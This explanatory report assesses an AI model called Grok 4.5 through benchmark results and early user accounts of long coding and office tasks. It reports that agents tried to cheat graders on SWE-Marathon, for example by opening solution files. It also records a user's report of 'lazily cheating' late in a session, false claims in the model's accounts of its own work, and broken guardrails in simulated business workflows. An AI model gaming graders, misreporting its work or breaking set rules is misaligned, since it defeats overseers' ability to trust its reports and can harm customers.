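The rating doesn't measure how much of the work was right. If every model's spreadsheet had a serious error, one would still win each comparison. Ratings also change with the version of the test, so a lower rating on a different version doesn't necessarily mean that a model got worse. Opus 4.8 was rated 1890 in June on an older scale, 290 points higher than in July, and Grok 4.5 is now rated 1388 on version 2.1.

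### The claim to lead on GDPval+

SpaceXAI later promoted a more favorable result on a test called GDPval+. Enterprise DNA's *xAI claims Grok 4.5 plus its "Grok Build" agent beat GPT-5.5* reported that Musk shared the scores on his account. GDPval+ is a set of tasks from Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for training and testing AI models. Despite its name, it is not an extension of OpenAI's test.

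Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 Testing Results* (2026) appeared the day the model was released. The company gave Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 one attempt each at about 2,000 tasks. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked each result against an expert's list of criteria, and a model passed a task only if its result met every criterion. Grok 4.5 passed 29% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 22% and Opus 4.8 21%.

| Field | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
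|---|---|---|
| Education | 58% | 35–42% |
| Legal | 40% | 27–28% |
| Quality assurance analysis | 37% | 19–27% |
| Healthcare | 35% | 23–25% |

A seven-point lead across 2,000 tasks is too large to be due to chance. Snorkel AI also sorted the failures by type. The most common, missing domain analysis, affected 40% of Grok 4.5's results and 51–52% of its rivals'. On one task about unpaid wages, only Grok 4.5 met every criterion, because it handled a legal detail in the pay calculation that the other models missed. But Opus 4.8 did best on the tasks for financial managers, which fits the Excel and banking test results.

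Grok 4.5 ran in Grok Build at SpaceXAI's request, while its two rivals ran in a version of Artificial Analysis' Stirrup harness that Snorkel AI had tuned for this kind of task. Snorkel AI found that the rivals did better in this version than in their makers' own agents, so the choice did not obviously handicap them. But the lead reflects Grok 4.5 and Grok Build combined, and Snorkel AI published no run of Grok 4.5 in Stirrup that would show how much the model contributed.

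Another reason for caution is that Snorkel AI offers GDPval+ for training as well as testing, and doesn't say whether SpaceXAI had bought any of the data. In November, Snorkel AI reported that training a Qwen model on 1,105 GDPval+ tasks had raised its score on part of OpenAI's GDPval from 31.9% to 40.7%, a gain slightly larger than Grok 4.5's lead over its rivals. There is no evidence that SpaceXAI trained on the tasks in this comparison, but Snorkel AI's report on this comparison doesn't rule it out.

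Enterprise DNA called the result "sponsor-adjacent" and noted that no independent lab had repeated it. None seems to have done so since. The closest independent check is GDPval-AA, which uses different tasks and a different grading method. Opus 4.8 finished ahead of Grok 4.5 on that benchmark.

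## What did early users report on long tasks, and do measurements agree?

Most early users liked Grok 4.5, and several rated it close to Anthropic's Opus models at programming. But hardly any of them described a long task, and the one who reported on a very long session said the model got worse as it went on. Grok 4.5 ranked among the better models of July 2026 on tests of long tasks, but it still failed most of the tasks.

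### What users tried

Most of the public accounts come from the week of the release. The launch thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, drew 1,454 comments. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who had been sceptical of earlier Grok models, shared several of them in *Notes on Grok 4.5*, along with results from other developers. Handy AI quoted more of the thread, and AINews (2026), a newsletter that condenses posts from X and other sites, collected reactions from launch day.

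| User | Task | What went well | What went badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| paradox460 | Removing the styling toolkit Tailwind from a project written in Elixir | Finished quickly and cheaply, where Opus had struggled | Nothing reported |
| jonathaneunice | Reviewing a full set of software tests | Found a serious old bug that earlier reviews had missed | Nothing reported |
| Matt Holt, author of the Caddy web server | Building an iOS app | Used Apple's own SwiftUI and Metal | Nothing reported |
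| Gene Kim | An advanced engineering task | Noticeably better output | A few hallucinated Python errors |
| jhanikhil | Optimising Aerospace, presumably the Mac window manager | Cut battery use by over 90% | Too thorough on simple matters |
| Teortaxes | A long session, task not named | Speed and decisiveness | "Lazily cheating" late in the session |
| Addy Osmani | Puzzles with a repeatedly scrambled Rubik's cube | Nothing reported | A few stumbles |

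The three write-ups of these accounts include no running times, so some of the jobs may have taken only minutes. At the advertised 80 tokens per second, Grok 4.5 would write its average output for a SWE-Bench Pro task in about 3 minutes and 20 seconds, not counting the time its tools take to run.

None of the accounts concerns finance or legal work either. The closest are the legal testimonials that Musk shared, but it is unclear whether those people used Grok 4.5. So there is almost no public record of anyone outside the companies trying the model on a job of several hours in the kinds of work that Cursor added to the advertising.

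Teortaxes, who posts about AI on X, gave the only account that places a failure at a particular point in a long session. The model seemed to "get tired" and started cutting corners at 247,000 tokens, about halfway through its 500,000-token context window. In the dashboard example from the first section, where each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent would reach that length after about 120 steps. It would also have passed the 200,000-token mark, where the price doubles. Teortaxes doesn't explain how the model cut corners, and the post describes one person's impression of one session, but it concerns the kind of work for which the companies promoted the model.

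A longer context window would at least have delayed running out of room. On launch day Musk said the window would probably return to one million tokens by the following week. That seems not to have happened, since GitHub still listed a limit of 500,000 tokens on 28 July and Artificial Analysis gives the same figure today.

The most favorable review came from a writer with years of experience using Grok. *Grok 4.5: xAI Finally Did It* (2026), published on the DevOps blog Falcao, reports that earlier versions would start a job with many steps well and then drift, forgetting a constraint from three steps before or editing the wrong file, whereas Grok 4.5 kept to its instructions and its tool calls worked the first time. But the review appeared on the day of the release, names no task, and judges the model by whether it can hold a purpose "across a dozen steps". That is a fair test of whether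 an agent is usable, but it has little bearing on a job of several hundred steps. The reviewer also said they had not tested the spreadsheet features.

Other users judged the model more generally. The developer Theo called it "pretty damn good" after what AINews described as extensive testing. On Hacker News, redox99 put it at the lower end of the Opus tier, level with GLM 5.2, and bashtoni called it "not the best at anything, and not the cheapest either". Omarsar0, who builds agent systems, rated it below Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 but thought this mattered little to people who combine several models, with Grok 4.5 carrying out the steps cheaply while a stronger model plans or reviews. Osmani similarly kept Grok 4.5 for fast, cost-sensitive work where mistakes matter less.

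These opinions fit the coding scores fairly well, but they are a poor sample. People are more likely to post about surprising results than ordinary ones, and low opinions of earlier Grok models made surprise more likely. SpaceXAI also offered free use for a limited time, and Cursor doubled its users' allowance for the first week, so some of the people who praised the value hadn't yet paid the normal price.

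### Reports from people with a stake in the model

Some of the most confident statements came from people who stood to gain from the launch. Musk cited strong feedback from the private test and said the company considered the model "roughly comparable to Opus 4.7, but much faster". That was a more modest comparison than "Opus-class", since Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8. He said the model's usefulness to engineers at Tesla and SpaceX mattered more than benchmark scores, but neither he nor those engineers, who work for his companies, published the tasks, running times or failures. Cursor's Aman Sanger called the model an enormous improvement over Composer 2.5 but also gave no example.

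GitHub has a weaker financial interest in Grok 4.5, which it sells through its Copilot assistant, because it also sells rival models. GitHub said the model did well in internal tests of coding in a terminal, especially when it ran several tools at once and took "direct action". It recommended the model for exploring code, getting past obstacles in complex tasks, and urgent work. It gave no scores and didn't mention failures or long unattended jobs.

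### SWE-Marathon

Of the four coding tests in SpaceXAI's launch announcement, Grok 4.5 came first only on SWE-Marathon. SpaceXAI reported that the model solved 29.0% of the tasks, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.8, 24.0% for Fable 5 and 16.0% for Opus 4.7.

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate that each of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, far longer than the tasks in most coding tests. The agent gets two to ten hours. The tasks include writing a C compiler, rebuilding the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language, and fine-tuning a small language model until it reaches a set score.

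In one task, the agent builds a chat service like Slack that runs on several servers. Software then runs 129 checks of the service's programming interface, 11 of its link to an older chat system, and three of how it handles a crash. In a second stage, an AI agent operates the service on screen as a user would. The final score is the lower of the two stages' scores, so a service that passes every check in the first stage can still fail because its buttons don't work.

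Desai and colleagues ran each system five times on every task, for a total of 100 attempts. The scores in SpaceXAI's chart are all whole numbers, which suggests the same procedure. Grok 4.5 would then have succeeded in three more attempts than Opus 4.8. The standard error of a score *p* from *n* attempts is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.29 × 0.71/100) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

If the attempts are independent, two equally good models would differ by at least three points about two-thirds of the time, and by at least five points, the gap between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, nearly half the time. Only the lead over Opus 4.7 is hard to attribute to chance. The attempts also cover just 20 different tasks, so they are a rougher guide to long projects in general than attempts at 100 different tasks would be.

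There are other reasons to be cautious about Grok 4.5's first place. SpaceXAI took the rival models' figures from their developers' documents or public leaderboards, and didn't say who ran Grok 4.5 or in which harness. It left GPT-5.5 out of the chart, although Desai and colleagues had tested that model. Desai and colleagues also published the tests and the agents' records in June, when xAI's web crawler was still collecting training data, though there is no evidence that Grok 4.5 was trained on any of this material.

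Still, 29% was a good result for the time. In June, none of the 13 combinations of model and harness that Desai and colleagues tested got above 30%. Grok 4.5 was probably about as good as the best of them, but it would still fail about seven attempts in ten.

Grok 4.5 looks weaker on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the independent test that comes closest to measuring long tasks, where Artificial Analysis measured only 10.6%. It did better on Mercor's APEX-SWE, whose tasks include building software in several stages and tracing faults. Its score there was 51.2%, give or take six points, second to Fable 5. It scored 65.0% on tasks that involve connecting systems, the highest figure Mercor had recorded for any model, but 37.3% on diagnosing faults.

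### How long attempts fail

Desai and colleagues' analysis makes Teortaxes' complaint more believable, though it predates Grok 4.5 and covers only other models. They had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed attempts and sort the 526 failures that were clearly the agent's fault.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
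| The agent tried to cheat the grader | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

GPT-5.5 found signs in 524 of the 526 failures that the agent had not tested its work properly. Better testing could plausibly have revealed the fault before the agent submitted the work. Poor checking looks like a minor cause in this table only because each failure has a single label.

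Cheating was also common. In 13.8% of all 1,300 attempts, the agent did something that looked like an attempt to get around the grader, such as opening a file with the solution, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear bypass. The graders caught every identified bypass. The rate varied widely by model, with GPT-5.5 submitting a bypass in 26.0% of its attempts and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Nobody has published the rate for Grok 4.5, which would be the most direct check on what Teortaxes saw.

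In many long attempts, agents also got stuck making the same tool call repeatedly, in one case 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, 41.9% of the attempts with the shortest runs of repeated calls passed, but only 3.2% of those with the longest. The Terminus 2 harness had to condense the agent's history in 71 scored attempts. None of them passed, compared with 8.9% of the rest. These are correlations, so repetition and condensing may not have caused the failures. Harder tasks take longer and fail more often anyway, and an agent may repeat itself because it is already failing.

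Grok 4.5's low token use does not necessarily hurt it on such jobs. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. Speed could even help, since nearly a third of the failures came from running out of time. This may partly explain why Grok 4.5 did better against its rivals here than on the shorter coding tests, but SpaceXAI published only the score.

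### Long office projects

For office work, the closest equivalent is AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks from four business projects, each lasting several weeks. The agent has to produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation from a company's files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some files contradict each other, and some contain requirements missing from the instructions.

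The projects in AA-Briefcase are long, but Opus 4.8 needed only about 24 minutes per task. The agent starts each task afresh, without its earlier submissions. AA-Briefcase therefore measures whether a model can find its way through a large, untidy set of documents, but not whether a mistake in week one spoils the work of week six.

Even so, no model did well on the tasks. In June, Fable 5 scored highest but met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks, and no model met more than half the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. The stronger models most often failed by leaving out part of what the task required. They also did worse when a criterion depended on more files, passing about 55% of the criteria that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

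Artificial Analysis hadn't run Grok 4.5 on the test at launch. It now rates the model 1276 on version 1.1, which combines the criteria with comparisons of two models' work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 on this scale. If the usual formula for such ratings roughly applies, Grok 4.5 would win about 83% of comparisons with GPT-5.5 at that setting.

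Grok 4.5 would win about 10% of comparisons with Claude Opus 5, which came out later in July and is rated 1653 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. The current leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is rated 1811. Opus 4.8's June rating of 1356 is on the older scale, so it can't show whether Grok 4.5 matched that model.

Mercor's APEX-Agents, the source of the banking and legal results in earlier sections, supports the same conclusion. Grok 4.5 passed 34.2% of the tasks across banking, law and management consulting, and ranked seventh. It did best in consulting, at 39.9%. It was clearly behind the leaders on this long professional work, although it was level with them on SWE-Marathon.

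### Tests that left the model out

Two organisations known for measuring long tasks have no result for Grok 4.5. One is METR, a research group that estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a human expert needs. In August, the latest Grok in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was Grok 4, added in July 2025. METR says it can't test every model, so the missing result is not a judgment on Grok 4.5.

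METR might have struggled to estimate the model's time horizon anyway. It considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, and the shortest SWE-Marathon task would take an expert about 40 hours. The time horizon is also based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent that finishes in 20 minutes may have done work that would take a person a morning. User reports that give only the model's running time therefore don't show how long the work would have taken a person.

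Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and deals with dishonest suppliers, and its score is the money it has at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The work covers many millions of tokens, so the test would show whether an agent stays coherent long after its context window has filled up, but Andon Labs seems to have published nothing on Grok 4.5. For its summer round, in which models ran competing machines, it chose Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

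### More right answers and more wrong ones

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in economically important fields, is relevant to long jobs that nobody checks. A model must answer each question from memory or decline. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 answered 52% correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, but its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%.

That second figure is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that 54% of the model's answers were wrong. The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, and gives the share of those on which it offered a wrong answer instead of declining. The share of all questions that it answered wrongly is

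(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

which is 0.65 × 0.25 = 16% for Grok 4.3 and 0.48 × 0.54 = 26% for Grok 4.5.

| Out of 100 questions | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 35 | 52 |
| Wrong | 16 | 26 |
| Declined | 49 | 22 |
| Right, as a share of the answers given | 68% | 67% |

The last row shows that both models were right about two times in three when they gave an answer. Grok 4.5 has more factual knowledge, but it also answers many questions that Grok 4.3 would have declined, and it gets roughly a third of those wrong. Artificial Analysis observes that larger models commonly have more knowledge and more confidence, and Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor. The test's overall index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rose from 18 for Grok 4.3 to 26 for Grok 4.5.

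This may be a good trade for someone asking single questions, but in a long unsupervised task, a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. If an agent building a financial model leaves a country's corporate tax rate blank and says so, the analyst can fill it in. If it enters the wrong rate from memory, the error spreads through the valuation, as the wrong growth rate did in the earlier cash flow example, and into any slides the agent makes from it.

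Suppose the job depends on five such facts, each as hard as a question on the test, and the agent never looks anything up. Grok 4.5 would get at least one wrong 78% of the time (1 − 0.74⁵) and leave about one blank on average. Grok 4.3 would get at least one wrong 59% of the time, but it would leave between two and three blank on average. Grok 4.5's work would therefore look nearly complete but usually contain a hidden error.

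These percentages overstate the errors to expect in ordinary work, because the test questions are hard and most jobs involve plenty of facts that the model usually gets right. An agent can also search the web or read the user's files. If it looked up four facts in five and got 95% of those right, its error rate per fact would fall from 26% to about 9%, and the chance of at least one error in five facts would fall from 78% to 38%. This only works if the agent searches when it should. A model is less likely to look up an answer when it is confident but wrong, so telling it to give a source for every figure is safer than letting it decide when to search.

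Having the source at hand doesn't guarantee a right answer either. On AA-LCR, which asks questions about documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, Grok 4.5 scores 79.3%. On GDP.pdf, which gives the model an average of about 46 pages of professional documents per task and requires it to meet every criterion on a list, Grok 4.5 succeeds in 18.8% of its attempts. The later Grok 4.7 still made serious false statements in Harvey's legal tasks, where the agent's folder held everything it needed.

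A user also can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did, because about one in six of Grok 4.5's reports on SpaceXAI's FalseClaimBench contained a false claim. Omarsar0's arrangement, with a second model as reviewer, would catch some of these errors. It would work best if the reviewer had to open the sources itself and came from another company, since a related model may make the same mistakes.

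### Broken rules in office software

An agent working in a company's live systems can do damage that a later review can't undo, such as emailing the wrong customer. AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with tasks from the software company Zapier, tests for this. The agent carries out 657 private workflows in simulated versions of programs like Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each workflow has objectives the agent must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that it must not break. For example, an agent might have to remind every customer with an unpaid invoice except one who is disputing the bill.

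If the agent breaks a single guardrail, it scores zero for that workflow. Otherwise it scores the percentage of objectives it achieved. At launch, Handy AI reported 51.4% for Grok 4.5, 48.6% for Fable 5 and 48.5% for Opus 4.8. These averages include partial credit, so Grok 4.5 probably completed fewer than 51.4% of the workflows in full. Artificial Analysis runs each task once, and with 657 tasks the standard error of a score is up to two points, so Grok 4.5's lead of about three points may be due to chance.

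Handy AI reports that Grok 4.5 also broke more rules than Opus 4.8, with 0.63 violations per task against 0.55. Artificial Analysis (2026) confirms the Opus 4.8 figure in an article published two days before Grok 4.5's release, but only Handy AI reports the 0.63. The same article gives GPT-5.5 a slightly higher rate of 0.66, so Handy AI overstated the result when it singled out Grok 4.5 as the worst.

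Grok 4.5 broke rules in at most 48.6% of the workflows, or 319 of 657. A workflow with a violation scores zero and any other scores at most 100%, so an average score of 51.4% means that at least 51.4% of the workflows had no violations. The average of 0.63 violations per workflow comes to about 414 in total, so some workflows must have had two or more.

At this rate, a company that ran 100 such workflows a day would see about 63 broken rules, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8 and 66 for GPT-5.5. All three models break rules too often to work in customers' accounts without a person approving the riskier steps. The workflows are also short. Artificial Analysis allows 50 turns, and Opus 4.8 used 14 on average, so an agent that works for hours has many more chances to break a rule.

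The "direct action" that GitHub praised and the decisiveness that Teortaxes liked could be part of the cause, since an agent that acts quickly has less time to notice a restriction. But Grok 4.3 had the opposite fault. It took just 13 turns per task, and Artificial Analysis thought it was declaring tasks finished too soon. Users who remembered Grok 4.3 had good reason to find Grok 4.5 more dependable, and on this test it was more dependable at getting work done.

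Artificial Analysis now lists Grok 4.5 at 57.9% on AutomationBench-AA, up from 51.4%, but doesn't explain the rise. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with 79.3%, which means that it followed the rules in at least that share of the workflows.
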